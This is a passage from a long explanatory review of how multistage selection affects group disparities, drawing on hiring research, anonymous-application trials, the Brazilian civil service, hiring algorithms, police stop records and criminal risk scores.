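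### When a test seems less accurate for one group

Screening can also make a test appear to predict performance better for one group than for another. Psychologists call such a difference *differential validity*, where validity means the correlation between test scores and later performance. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Berry, Clark and McClure found average correlations between cognitive tests and job performance of 0.19 for white employees and 0.16 for Black employees. The correlations were 0.34 and 0.30 in education, and 0.34 and 0.17 in the military. Berry and colleagues did not have the data to correct for range restriction within each group.

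Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, tested whether range restriction could explain these gaps in validity. They simulated applicants for whom the test was equally valid in both groups, with a true correlation of 0.30. Black applicants averaged 0.86 standard deviations lower on the test and made up 10% of the pool. After selecting the top half on the test, the researchers found a correlation of 0.19 among the white people selected and 0.15 among the Black people selected. The cutoff removed a larger share of the Black applicants, which narrowed the range of their scores more. Across the scenarios, most of the gaps created by selection were 0.04 to 0.05, which could account for the observed differences in employment and education but not the much larger one in the military.

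The usual correction for range restriction applies the average amount of restriction to both groups, which can leave a false difference in validity between them. In another simulation where the true correlation was 0.30 in both groups, this correction gave 0.32 for white people and 0.25 for Black people. Correcting each group separately recovered 0.30 for both. When the researchers simulated a test that was more valid for white applicants, range restriction exaggerated the difference.

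The illusion would probably be weaker after a human filter, because the recruiter's impression correlates only partly with the tool's scores. In the earlier example with cutoffs of 0 for A and 1 for B, the standard deviation of the tool's scores fell to 0.92 in A and 0.89 in B. If the tool's true validity is 0.30 in both groups, and the recruiter's impression doesn't help predict performance beyond the score, the correlations among candidates who pass the filter are about 0.28 in A and 0.27 in B. A larger gap would be harder to explain by the filter alone, unless the recruiter and the tool agree closely or the recruiter has other information about performance.

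### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these calculations assume that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group. Records published by Roth and colleagues can be used to check this assumption for a single test. They cover applicants for two kinds of state jobs and for federal professional jobs, as well as people who took the ACT, a US college admissions test. For each set, the researchers counted how many Black and white people would pass at different cutoffs. If the assumption held exactly, the pass rates at every cutoff would imply the same standardized difference between the two groups. The table shows the differences calculated from those counts.

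| Share of all applicants who pass | Administrative assistants | Engineering assistants | Federal professionals | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.08 |

The assumption works very well for the ACT and acceptably for the state jobs. It works least well for the federal jobs, where the standard deviation of scores was 12.9 for Black applicants and 7.9 for white applicants. For those jobs, an employer who estimated the group difference from a lenient cutoff would predict too large a disparity at a strict cutoff. These records cover only one test at a time, so they don't show whether the assumption still works after two or three stages.

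Oswald, Converse and Putka (2014), in *Generating Race, Gender, and Other Subgroup Data in Personnel Selection Simulations*, point out a technical flaw in nearly all earlier simulations, which is that adding group differences to simulated data changes the correlations the researchers meant to set. The change is usually minimal. In the test-order example, a correlation of 0.24 within each group becomes about 0.26 in the whole applicant pool.

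Strict cutoffs are less realistic for a human filter. The recruiters whom Alvarez and colleagues studied sometimes searched only part of the list, and a tired or hurried recruiter may pass an applicant they would reject at another time. This inconsistency lowers the correlation between the recruiter's decisions and the tool's scores, so the filter changes the distribution of scores among those who pass less than the formulas predict. De Corte and colleagues also leave out people who withdraw or decline an offer, which could matter if one group does so more often.

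The inputs are uncertain too. De Corte and colleagues repeated some of their calculations 10,000 times, drawing the group differences and correlations from the range found in earlier research. For one process that started with the cognitive test, the cumulative ratio was between 0.20 and 0.51 in 90% of the runs. The ranking of the options was much more stable. When the cognitive test and the interview each passed half, with a lenient conscientiousness test between them, starting with the cognitive test gave the higher ratio in 99.8% of the runs. The method is better at comparing designs than at predicting the disparity an employer will see.

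*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) revises several of the inputs. It gives a Black–white difference of 0.79 for cognitive tests instead of 1.00. The differences for structured interviews and biodata are still 0.23 and 0.33, and the small difference in conscientiousness now favours Black applicants. Repeating the test-order calculation with 0.79 and the other inputs unchanged gives a cumulative ratio of 0.40 with the cognitive test first and 0.35 with the interview first, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 before. The disparity is smaller, but changing the order of the tests affects it about as much as before.

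The estimates of validity changed more. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier meta-analyses overcorrected for range restriction because they applied corrections from studies of applicants to studies of current employees, where earlier screening had usually restricted scores much less. The estimated validity of cognitive tests falls from 0.51 to 0.31, or to 0.23 with the latest data, while that of structured interviews falls from 0.51 to 0.42. Some psychologists dispute the revision. If the revision is right, the cognitive test, which contributed most to the disparity in the three-stage example, is also much less useful than employers had believed. Using revised figures for six selection methods, Berry, Lievens and colleagues conclude in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* that dropping cognitive tests generally sacrifices little or no validity and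 substantially reduces adverse impact. Raising the adverse impact ratio to 0.80 would still require giving up some validity.

The revised figures also include unstructured interviews, perhaps the closest equivalent to a recruiter's informal judgement. These have a Black–white difference of 0.32 and a validity of only 0.19. With a difference of that size, a first stage that passes a quarter of white applicants would have a stage ratio of about 0.64. The figures can't show how much of the difference is bias. They also include no algorithmic tools. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for enough evidence on game-based tests, recorded video interviews and automated essay scoring. To use this arithmetic for a human-first process, an employer would need to measure the group difference in its own tool's scores and how closely those scores agree with its recruiters' ratings,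 ideally by having both rate the same unscreened applicants.

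## Experiments and firm records on hiring

The calculations for multistage selection start from assumed group differences. Researchers have studied how employers actually treat applicants by sending out fictional applications, hiding applicants' names and analysing hiring records. In most of these studies, people make the decisions at every stage. When an algorithm is involved, it usually replaces the recruiter or screens applicants before the recruiter does.

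### How one rejection leads to another

An ordinary audit sends employers applications that differ only in the name and compares the replies. This measures *direct discrimination*, the unequal treatment of people with the same record. But the record may itself reflect earlier discrimination. Someone whom employers unfairly turned down for a first job has no experience to list when applying for a second. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, call this indirect disadvantage *systemic discrimination* and developed the *iterated audit* to measure both kinds. In its application to work experience, it has four steps:

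1. The researchers send out applications with no work experience under distinctively white and distinctively Black names, and compare the callback rates.
2. They send out similar applications that list one earlier job. The replies show how much direct discrimination experienced applicants face and how much experience helps each group.
3. They estimate how many people in each group would have gained experience, using the callback rates from step 1, the share of callbacks that lead to job offers, and the number of jobs available locally.
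4. They calculate how Black applicants would do in the second round if they had experience as often as white applicants. The distance from there up to the white applicants' result is direct discrimination, and the distance down to the Black applicants' actual result is systemic discrimination.

The detailed estimates come from a full draft by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), who sent about 1,000 applications to US automotive firms. An earlier audit had found large racial gaps in that sector.

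| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

The researchers also surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants and 71% of callbacks to experienced ones would lead to an offer. With eight openings, the median for an area, nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic, and an ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have missed that part.

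A simplified version of the calculation shows where this figure comes from. Suppose everyone applies for eight jobs in each round and the employers decide independently. In the first round, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get a job. In the second round, 82% and 62% do. If Black applicants had experience as often as white applicants, 71% of them would get a job in the second round. Equal experience would close 9 points of the 20-point gap, which is the systemic part, and the other 11 points are direct discrimination. If everyone applied for only one job per round, the systemic part would be about 1 point, because hardly anyone would gain experience. With 18 jobs it would be about 5 points, because most people in both groups would gain experience.

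These figures make the split look more certain than it is. Experience raised the callback rate by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 for white applicants, although this difference was only marginally significant. If the systemic part is instead calculated by estimating how white applicants would do with Black applicants' experience, it falls from 9 points to 4. Bohren, Hull and Imas acknowledge that the order of the decomposition can affect the result.

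This experiment covers two successive employers, with people making the decisions at both, whereas human-first screening happens within one hiring process. But applicants a recruiter rejects usually apply elsewhere, with less experience than they would otherwise have had. A scoring tool that rewards experience would then rank them lower, even if it had no information about race.

In a second experiment, researchers had a language model write recommendation letters for male and female candidates with identical CVs, then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates for science and technology jobs. Women with letters written for women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on likelihood of hiring than men with letters written for men. When the women had letters written for men, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Almost all of the disadvantage came from the letters' wording,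 so a comparison of identical applications would have missed it.

### Evaluators who know about the earlier bias

In the models of later evaluators, an evaluator who knows that the first stage was biased can correct for it. An earlier version of the same paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), reports different experiments that test whether people make this correction.

In one experiment, hiring managers rated CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers based the work histories on an audit in which Black applicants had got less far than equally qualified white applicants, and told the managers how the differences in experience had arisen. The managers still rated CVs with Black names and work histories typical of Black applicants about 0.2 standard deviations below CVs with white names and work histories typical of white applicants. Changing only the name made little difference to the ratings.

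In another experiment, participants predicted how many tasks a worker had completed. Recommenders saw a signal biased according to the worker's randomly assigned group, and evaluators saw only the recommenders' assessments. Both knew about the bias and were paid for accuracy. The recommenders corrected part of the bias, but the evaluators made no statistically significant correction. The reversal seen in the earlier field experiment on a mathematics forum therefore doesn't happen automatically. An employer can't count on a second human evaluator to undo a recruiter's bias just because the evaluator knows about it.

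### Hiding names from the first filter

If anonymous applications keep recruiters from knowing applicants' gender or origin at the first screening, recruiters can't hold one group to a higher standard, though they may still treat groups differently based on other information on the CV.

*Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) reports on a pilot in Gothenburg, Sweden, between 2004 and 2006. Two city districts hid names, gender and country of origin from managers until they had chosen whom to interview. A third district hired as usual. The data cover 3,529 applicants for 109 positions. The table shows differences in percentage points between otherwise similar applicants for the same job.

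| | Women compared with men | Non-Western compared with Swedish origin |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, usual procedure | −6.0 | −8.9 |
| Interview, anonymous procedure | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| Job offer, usual procedure | −3.8 | −2.1 |
| Job offer, anonymous procedure | +2.9 | −2.4 |

With anonymous applications, neither the gender gap nor the ethnic gap in interviews was statistically significant. Women's chances of a job offer also rose, but those of non-Western applicants did not. The obvious explanation is that managers discriminated once they met the applicants at the interview. The review *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* also warns that anonymity may only postpone discrimination.

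The Gothenburg data are too sparse to confirm this. About a quarter of the people interviewed under the anonymous procedure got an offer. If the extra non-Western interviewees had received offers at the same rate, the 8-point rise in interviews would have raised non-Western applicants' offer rate by about 2 points. The estimated effect on offers was −0.3 points with a standard error of 2, which is consistent with both no gain and the full 2-point gain. The city also didn't choose the districts at random. Åslund and Nordström Skans argue that the districts hired from the same labour market, and they control for detailed qualifications.

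Under the usual procedure, women were less likely than men to get an interview, and those who got one were 16 percentage points less likely than male interviewees to get an offer. This conflicts with the simple expectation that women who pass a screen that is harder for them might be stronger than the men who pass it. The most likely reason for the lower offer rate is that the same managers made both decisions, so any bias could affect both. A scoring tool at the second stage wouldn't reproduce those managers' preferences unless its training data or inputs reflected them.

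In France, anonymity had the opposite effect. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a trial that the public employment service ran in 2009 and 2010. An agent first picked applicants who matched the job, and the employer then received their CVs, at random, with or without names. Minority candidates were people with an immigrant background or from deprived neighbourhoods. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that the interview gap between minority and other candidates grew from 2.4 points with names to 13 points without. The hiring gap grew by 3.7 points.

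Behaghel and colleagues explain this partly by who took part. The trial was voluntary, and the 62% of invited firms that joined tended to be well disposed towards minority candidates. Anonymity stopped them from acting on this. Minority candidates also had gaps in their work history more often, and the firms seemed readier to overlook a gap when they knew the candidate's background, which anonymity hid. The French government abandoned plans for compulsory anonymity in 2015, although the trial covered only volunteers.

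*Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* found that anonymity increased the hiring of applicants with foreign names in a Finnish pilot. It also concluded that letting managers opt in changes which of them take part, and this supports the idea that volunteering matters. Announcing the anonymous procedure attracted more applications from women, so the policy changed the applicant pool as well as the filter.

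None of these trials used a scoring algorithm. But an algorithm without access to group membership would be in a similar position to the French employers with anonymous CVs. If it has learned that gaps in employment predict poor performance, it will count a gap against everyone equally, even if gaps are a weaker sign of poor performance in one group. The algorithm could then penalise a gap that a sympathetic recruiter had overlooked at the first stage. This is a deduction from the French results, and no study has tested it.

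### Less discretion in Brazil's public sector

An employer can also reduce bias by giving evaluators less freedom to decide. In *Designing Gender Equity*, Mocanu studied this using more than 35 million official documents on public hiring in Brazil. The 1988 constitution required public employers to hire impartially. Federal employers changed their methods immediately, for example by hiding candidates' names on written exams, while states and cities followed much later. Mocanu compared federal and state hiring for the same occupations.

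Women's final scores rose by 0.07 standard deviations and men's fell by about as much. The score gap narrowed in the written exams, which had become blind, but not significantly in the interviews and other non-written stages. Women's chance of being hired rose by 0.3 percentage points and men's fell by 0.4, which reduced the gender gap in hiring by about 44%. Women's application rate also rose by about 1 point relative to men's, so their share of hires grew both because they did better and because more of them applied.

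Employers complied in different ways, which let Mocanu estimate the effect of particular changes.

| Before | After | Effect on the gender gap in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Written exams only | The same exams, made blind | Fell by 0.5 points from 1.5 |
| Interviews or oral exams only | Blind written exams only | Fell by 7 points from almost 17 |
| Interviews or oral exams only | The same, plus a blind written exam | Fell by 5.9 points from almost 17 |
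| Both kinds | Both kinds, with the written exam made blind | No change on average, but fell if the written exam had enough weight |
| Both kinds | Blind written exams only | No change |

The last row is surprising because removing interviews removes the evaluators' best opportunity to favour men. Mocanu's explanation is that interviews also provide information about candidates, and that less precise screening disadvantages women. In these cases, the loss of information offset the reduction in bias. The comparisons rest on stronger assumptions than the overall result because employers chose how to comply.

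More recent records show that the interviewer matters too. Women scored the same as men on blind exams but about 4 percentage points lower on non-written exams. The gap shrank when more women sat on the hiring committee, mainly because male members then gave female candidates higher scores.

Adding a blind exam to an interview is fairly similar to adding an impartial algorithm to a human judgement. But Brazilian employers combined the two scores under fixed rules, so a good exam result could make up for a poor interview. A tool that scores only the people a recruiter has passed can't make up for a rejection, so it would probably act more like a low-weight exam, which had little effect in Brazil.

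### An algorithm trained on interviewed applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides the most detailed firm records on how a human filter affects a hiring algorithm. The researchers obtained 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed. The researchers then built two algorithms that could have chosen whom to interview. Both learned only from applicants whom recruiters had let through.

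The *supervised learning* algorithm predicts the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview, and picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The *exploring* algorithm starts from the same prediction but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*

where *B* = √[(*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)]

Here *x* is the list of an applicant's recorded facts, *x̄* is the average, and *V* measures how much those facts vary in the training data. The bonus is larger for applicants with unusual records and shrinks as more people like them enter the training data. Suppose the only recorded fact were a trait shared by 5% of the 2,617 people interviewed before 2018. The bonus would add about 0.17 to the score of an applicant with the trait and 0.01 to anyone else's. With many recorded facts, most applicants are unusual in some way, and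 Black and Hispanic applicants' bonuses were only slightly larger on average.

The researchers trained both algorithms on applications from before 2018 and tested them on the 39,947 that followed, keeping the number of interviews the same. The ratios in the table, calculated from the published shares, compare the pass rate of Black and Hispanic applicants with that of everyone else.

| | Black and Hispanic share | Ratio of pass rates | Women's share | Estimated share hired after interview |
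|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 13% | | 33% | |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9.4% | 0.69 | 34% | 10% |
| Chosen by supervised learning | 4.2% | 0.29 | 41% | 32% |
| Chosen by the exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 2.1 | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose people whom the company was much more likely to hire, and both chose more women than the recruiters did. Compared with the recruiters' selections, supervised learning more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants, while exploration more than doubled it. When the exploring algorithm had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, the share was 14%, still higher than the recruiters' share.

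These results describe algorithms that replace the recruiter, but Li and colleagues also used the algorithms to rank only people whom recruiters had already chosen to interview, which matches the human-first order. They estimated how strongly recruiters had favoured each person by training another model to predict the recruiters' choices. Among those interviewed, both algorithms' scores were positively related to being hired, but this human score was not. The company had hired 17–20% of the people whom only the supervised learning algorithm would have selected, and 5–8% of those whom only the human score would have selected.

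The choice of algorithm still affected diversity at this second stage. If the company had kept only the top-scoring half of its interviewees, the exploring algorithm would have selected a substantially more diverse group than supervised learning. Two algorithms can therefore produce different disparities even when they train on the same human-filtered records and score the same screened pool.

### Estimating outcomes for people who had no interview

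The hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates, because most of the applicants the algorithms chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues used *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants whom the recruiters rejected.

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm selects 200 applicants, 100 with one kind of record and 100 with another. Recruiters interviewed 10 of the first kind, of whom the company hired 3, and 2 of the second kind, of whom it hired 1. Each interviewee of the first kind then counts for 10 applicants and each of the second kind for 50, so the estimated hiring rate is (3 × 10 + 1 × 50) / 200, or 40%. If the company had hired neither interviewee of the second kind, the estimate would be 15%. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a few interviewees with the kind of record that recruiters rarely choose.

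It also assumes that recruiters didn't use information the researchers couldn't see to pick out the best people among those with similar records. Li and colleagues think this is plausible because the recruiters never met applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information as the researchers. They also tested the assumption, using the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If strict recruiters had been good at spotting unrecorded strengths, the company should have hired a larger share of the people they passed than of those passed by lenient recruiters. It hired a slightly smaller share.

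Random assignment to recruiters also allowed a separate check, using borderline applicants who get an interview only if their recruiter happens to be lenient. Among them, the company was more likely to hire people with high scores from either algorithm. Those with high supervised-learning scores were less likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high exploring scores were more likely to be. These results agree with the main ones without assuming that recruiters used only recorded facts, but they cover only borderline applicants.

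All three approaches measure quality by whether this company would hire someone, not by how well they would do the job. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among those 296, the algorithms' scores were, if anything, more closely related to good ratings than the human score was, but this is weak evidence.

### Why supervised learning reduced diversity

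Li and colleagues attribute the fall in diversity to supervised learning, which favours groups with a proven record and gives no weight to learning about others. The result may seem to contradict the theorem on bias reversal, since the algorithm learned from the outcomes of people who had passed the human screen. They trained it on outcomes partly to avoid copying the recruiters' decisions.

Their data suggest further reasons, although the link to the theorem is an inference. The theorem depends on screeners using unobservables well, and the test of strict and lenient recruiters showed no sign that they do. A recruiter who spends little time on each CV may be inaccurate rather than demanding, and then the bias needn't reverse.

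The outcome used for training also matters. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of interviewees in the later period but under 5% of hires over all the years. Their interviews therefore seem to have led to a hire only about half as often as other applicants' interviews did. An algorithm that predicts hiring will reflect this gap, whether the cause is interviewer bias, differences in preparation or something else. Declined offers don't explain the gap. When the researchers trained a supervised algorithm to predict offers instead, the Black and Hispanic share of the people it chose fell below 2%.

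Scarce data probably contributed. If the company hired a tenth of the 2,617 people interviewed in the training period, and under 5% of those hires were Black or Hispanic, the algorithm had only about a dozen successful examples from these groups, too few to learn much about which of their applicants were likely to succeed. The exploring algorithm addressed the same scarcity by giving unusual applicants a bonus.

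In any case, there isn't necessarily a contradiction. The theorem compares an algorithm's predictions under more and less biased recruiters. It doesn't imply that the group will outrank others, or that the algorithm will choose more of its members than the recruiter did.

An exploring algorithm would have less room to correct such problems if humans screened applicants first. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the algorithm would select 50 theatre graduates for interviews, but recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them. Because their analysis used past records, the algorithm could learn only from those 5. An algorithm used after a recruiter's screening would always have this limit.

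Exploration is most useful when a group's prospects change. In a simulation in which Black applicants' chances of being hired steadily rose, the exploring algorithm detected the rise much sooner than supervised learning, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had few chances to detect it.

### Changing where the algorithm comes in

Few studies vary the order of human and algorithmic stages. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, an AI system offered recruiters a list of recommended candidates for each of 58,765 vacancies at the Danish job portal Jobindex. The paper's comparison closest to varying the order is between cases where recruiters looked at the list before searching the CV database themselves and cases where they skipped it and only searched. The search results didn't show names, photographs or gender.

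In this study, Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the rate at which recruiters contacted women divided by the rate for men. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list of recommended candidates and 0.85 when they looked at it. It was 0.88 among the candidates recruiters found through their own search after looking at the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the recommendations benefits the later search.

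But recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, and those vacancies differed from the rest. If recruiters had contacted the algorithm's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.71 for the vacancies where they looked at the list. The figure of 0.70 for all vacancies implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. That gap of about 0.03 is most of the 0.04 difference in the recruiters' own results, so the mix of jobs could explain much of the list's apparent benefit.

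*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised tests of interviews that an AI system conducts and scores before a recruiter reviews the candidates. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, while others saw only the CV and a score based on the CV. A hiring manager who didn't know which group a candidate came from then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. The manager passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it.

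Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger skills in the AI interview. This suggests that recruiters who screened first, with only the CV, would probably reject some of these people before the AI could interview them. The experiment didn't test that order, and its main results don't compare groups of candidates.

In the second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, the researchers randomly required some applicants to take the AI interview. Only about a quarter of those invited completed it. Gender, education and other recorded facts together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. However, Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues, with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which an AI-scored interview reduced the share of people who continued their application by about 53%.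 It deterred women and the most qualified applicants most. If a recruiter screens applicants before inviting them to such an interview, dropping out acts as a second filter, and the tool could score an unequal pool even if the recruiter passed men and women at the same rate.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues on how the order of AI and human stages influences procedural justice. That work concerns how people judge the process, not which applicants get through. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned vacancies to either a human-first or an algorithm-first process and compared the resulting group disparities.

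A planned experiment comes close to testing a human screen before algorithmic scoring, although it involves no algorithm. Kim, Kim and Sung (2025), in their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "The Effects and Dynamics of Blind Hiring"*, intend to have more than 100 human resources staff and more than 100 software engineers rate the same students' CVs, with or without names. The engineers will also see the students' code. Because both groups will rate all the candidates, not just those who pass a first screen, the researchers can combine the ratings to simulate a two-stage process. If a scoring tool replaced the engineers, the same design would show who gets through when the human screens first and when the tool does.

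## Records from courts, child welfare and lending

In criminal justice, child welfare and lending, a person usually makes a decision about a case before a tool scores it. Records from these settings are extensive, but they contain little information about the people whom that first decision left out.

### How stop records can hide bias

Police usually write a report when they stop someone, but not when they see someone and don't stop them. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that these missing reports can hide racial bias or make it appear reversed. In their example, officers stop white people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop non-white people whatever they are doing. The white people they stop are then more dangerous on average, so officers use force on a larger share of them than of the non-white people they stop.

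Suppose, with invented numbers, that police see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people in the same circumstances.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious situations | 100, with force in 30 | 100, with force in 35 |
| Stops in minor situations | 0 | 100, with force in 10 |
| All stops | 100, with force in 30% | 200, with force in 22.5% |

A comparison of all stops suggests a bias of 7.5 percentage points against white people. But if the 200 Black people had been white, police would have stopped only the 100 in serious situations and used force on about 30 of them. They actually used force on 45, so race accounts for 15 uses of force, or 7.5 per 100 stops of Black people. In general, under Knox and colleagues' assumptions,

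effect of race among stopped Black people = difference in the records + ρ × rate of force among stopped white people

where ρ is the share of stops of Black people that police would not have made if the person had been white. In the example, this is −7.5 + 0.5 × 30 = 7.5. More detailed records of each stop don't remove the problem, because the white people whom police ignored in minor situations aren't in the data. The records can't reveal ρ either, since any value from 0 to just under 1 is consistent with them.

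Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to about 5 million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, part of the stop-and-frisk data that Rambachan and Roth used for their simulation. They used an earlier study to estimate ρ at about 0.32 for Black people and 0.35 for Hispanic people. The conventional comparison implies that 10% of the uses of force against these groups would not have happened to white people, while the corrected figure is 39%. A *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports a coding error that slightly changed some of the other estimates but none of the conclusions.

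The correction assumes that police record every use of force and never stop a white person where they would have let a Black person go. It also assumes that force is at least as likely in stops that police would make regardless of race as in discriminatory stops. The most demanding assumption is that police encounter both groups in similar circumstances, once the analyst accounts for recorded facts such as place and time. Testing this requires data on people whom police didn't stop.

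### Judging a later decision on its own

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) reply that an analyst can measure discrimination at a later stage even if the earlier stage was discriminatory. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrested person's file and decides whether to bring charges. They ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same file had described a person of another race. The arrest happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so it is background to that decision.

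The method needs two conditions. *Subset ignorability* means that, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, a person's recorded race is unrelated to what the prosecutor would decide if the file described that person as Black, and to what the prosecutor would decide if it described them as white. In practice, the analyst needs data on nearly everything that influenced the prosecutor, but not on everything that influenced the police. *Overlap* means that every kind of case includes people of both races.

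If the table showed a prosecutor's charges instead of uses of force, the prosecutor would have charged 35% of Black people and 30% of white people in the serious cases, a 5-point gap that the overall rates hide. The minor cases allow no comparison of how the prosecutor treats the two groups because none involves a white person.

In Gaebler and colleagues' simulations, estimates of the prosecutor's discrimination were accurate at every level of police discrimination they tried, as long as the data included the officer's report. Without the report, the estimates were too low, because arrested Black people in the simulation were less likely to have been dealing drugs and the analyst could no longer adjust for this.

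The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Knox and colleagues mostly ask what would have happened if the person had been of another race from the start of the encounter, which includes any effect of race on the stop itself. They also consider the effect of race on the later decision alone, but doubt that an analyst can isolate it in policing, where an officer's unrecorded suspicion can influence both the stop and the use of force. Gaebler and colleagues agree that cases with a single decision maker are difficult, and their method works best when a second person makes the later decision from a written file.

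Researchers analyzed 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other facts, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. An omitted factor as influential as criminal history could not reverse the estimate's sign, but one as influential as the alleged offence could. In the most extreme case the researchers considered, the true effect could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race probably had a limited effect on charging in this county.

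In the 1,637 drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates. Yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. The stage ratio for charging was close to 1, so the disparity came from earlier stages or from differences in behaviour.

In *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel examined several stages of decisions about pretrial detention. They found weaker evidence of discrimination with conventional tests of the detention outcome than with their wider analysis.

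### A risk score for arrested people

Neither side of this debate studied a risk score, but both arguments apply to one that a court calculates only after an arrest. A tool's inputs are all on record, so Gaebler and colleagues' first condition is easy to meet. But the result is uninformative if the formula doesn't use race. Changing the race in someone's file then leaves the score the same, so the tool's measured discrimination is zero regardless of what the police did.

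Knox and colleagues' approach would estimate how many Black people have a high score only because police arrested them in a situation where they would not have arrested a white person. Suppose 40% of arrested white people and 35% of arrested Black people get a high score. Suppose also that ρ is 0.3, so police would have arrested only 70% of the arrested Black people had they been white. The tool would have given 40% of that 70% a high score, which is 28% of the original group. Race therefore accounts for 7 of every 35 high scores among arrested Black people, even though they get high scores less often than arrested white people.

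Past arrests also affect the score itself. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by Black people and one in ten by white people. After 20 offences, a Black person has four arrests on average and a white person has two, so a risk score based on arrests will be higher for the Black person. Comparing people with the same number of arrests hides this, because the white people in the comparison have committed more offences.

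Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the size of this effect for four risk scores in current use. They calculated the scores for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest, added simulated offences to the records, and repeated the comparison. The table shows how much higher Black people scored than comparable white people, in percentage points of each score's range.

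| Score | Similar arrest records | Similar estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The second column depends on applying national arrest rates to one county and on assumptions about who committed the unrecorded offences. The gap stayed fairly stable when Zilka and colleagues varied those assumptions. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, for whom the survey data were limited. Their comparison leaves out people who have offended but have never been arrested.

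The distortion probably varies by offence. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find mainly through patrols and stops. For violent crime, the racial mix of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest data.

These tools are often built to predict new arrests, which raises the same problem. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates a gap of 12% to 19% between the recorded reoffending rates of otherwise similar Black and white people in data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The paper suggests that arrests are biased but calls the evidence inconclusive.

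In Rambachan and Roth's search example, bias reversal lowers the predicted risk for Black people. This effect may be weaker or absent in a model trained on new arrests, because police who arrest Black people too readily the first time may do so again.

### Families whom someone has reported

In child welfare, the first filter is the decision to report a family. In Allegheny County, thousands of people make that decision, including teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and anonymous callers. The most recent evaluation of the county's screening tool is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the tool. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's residents, but about half of the referrals involve a Black child.

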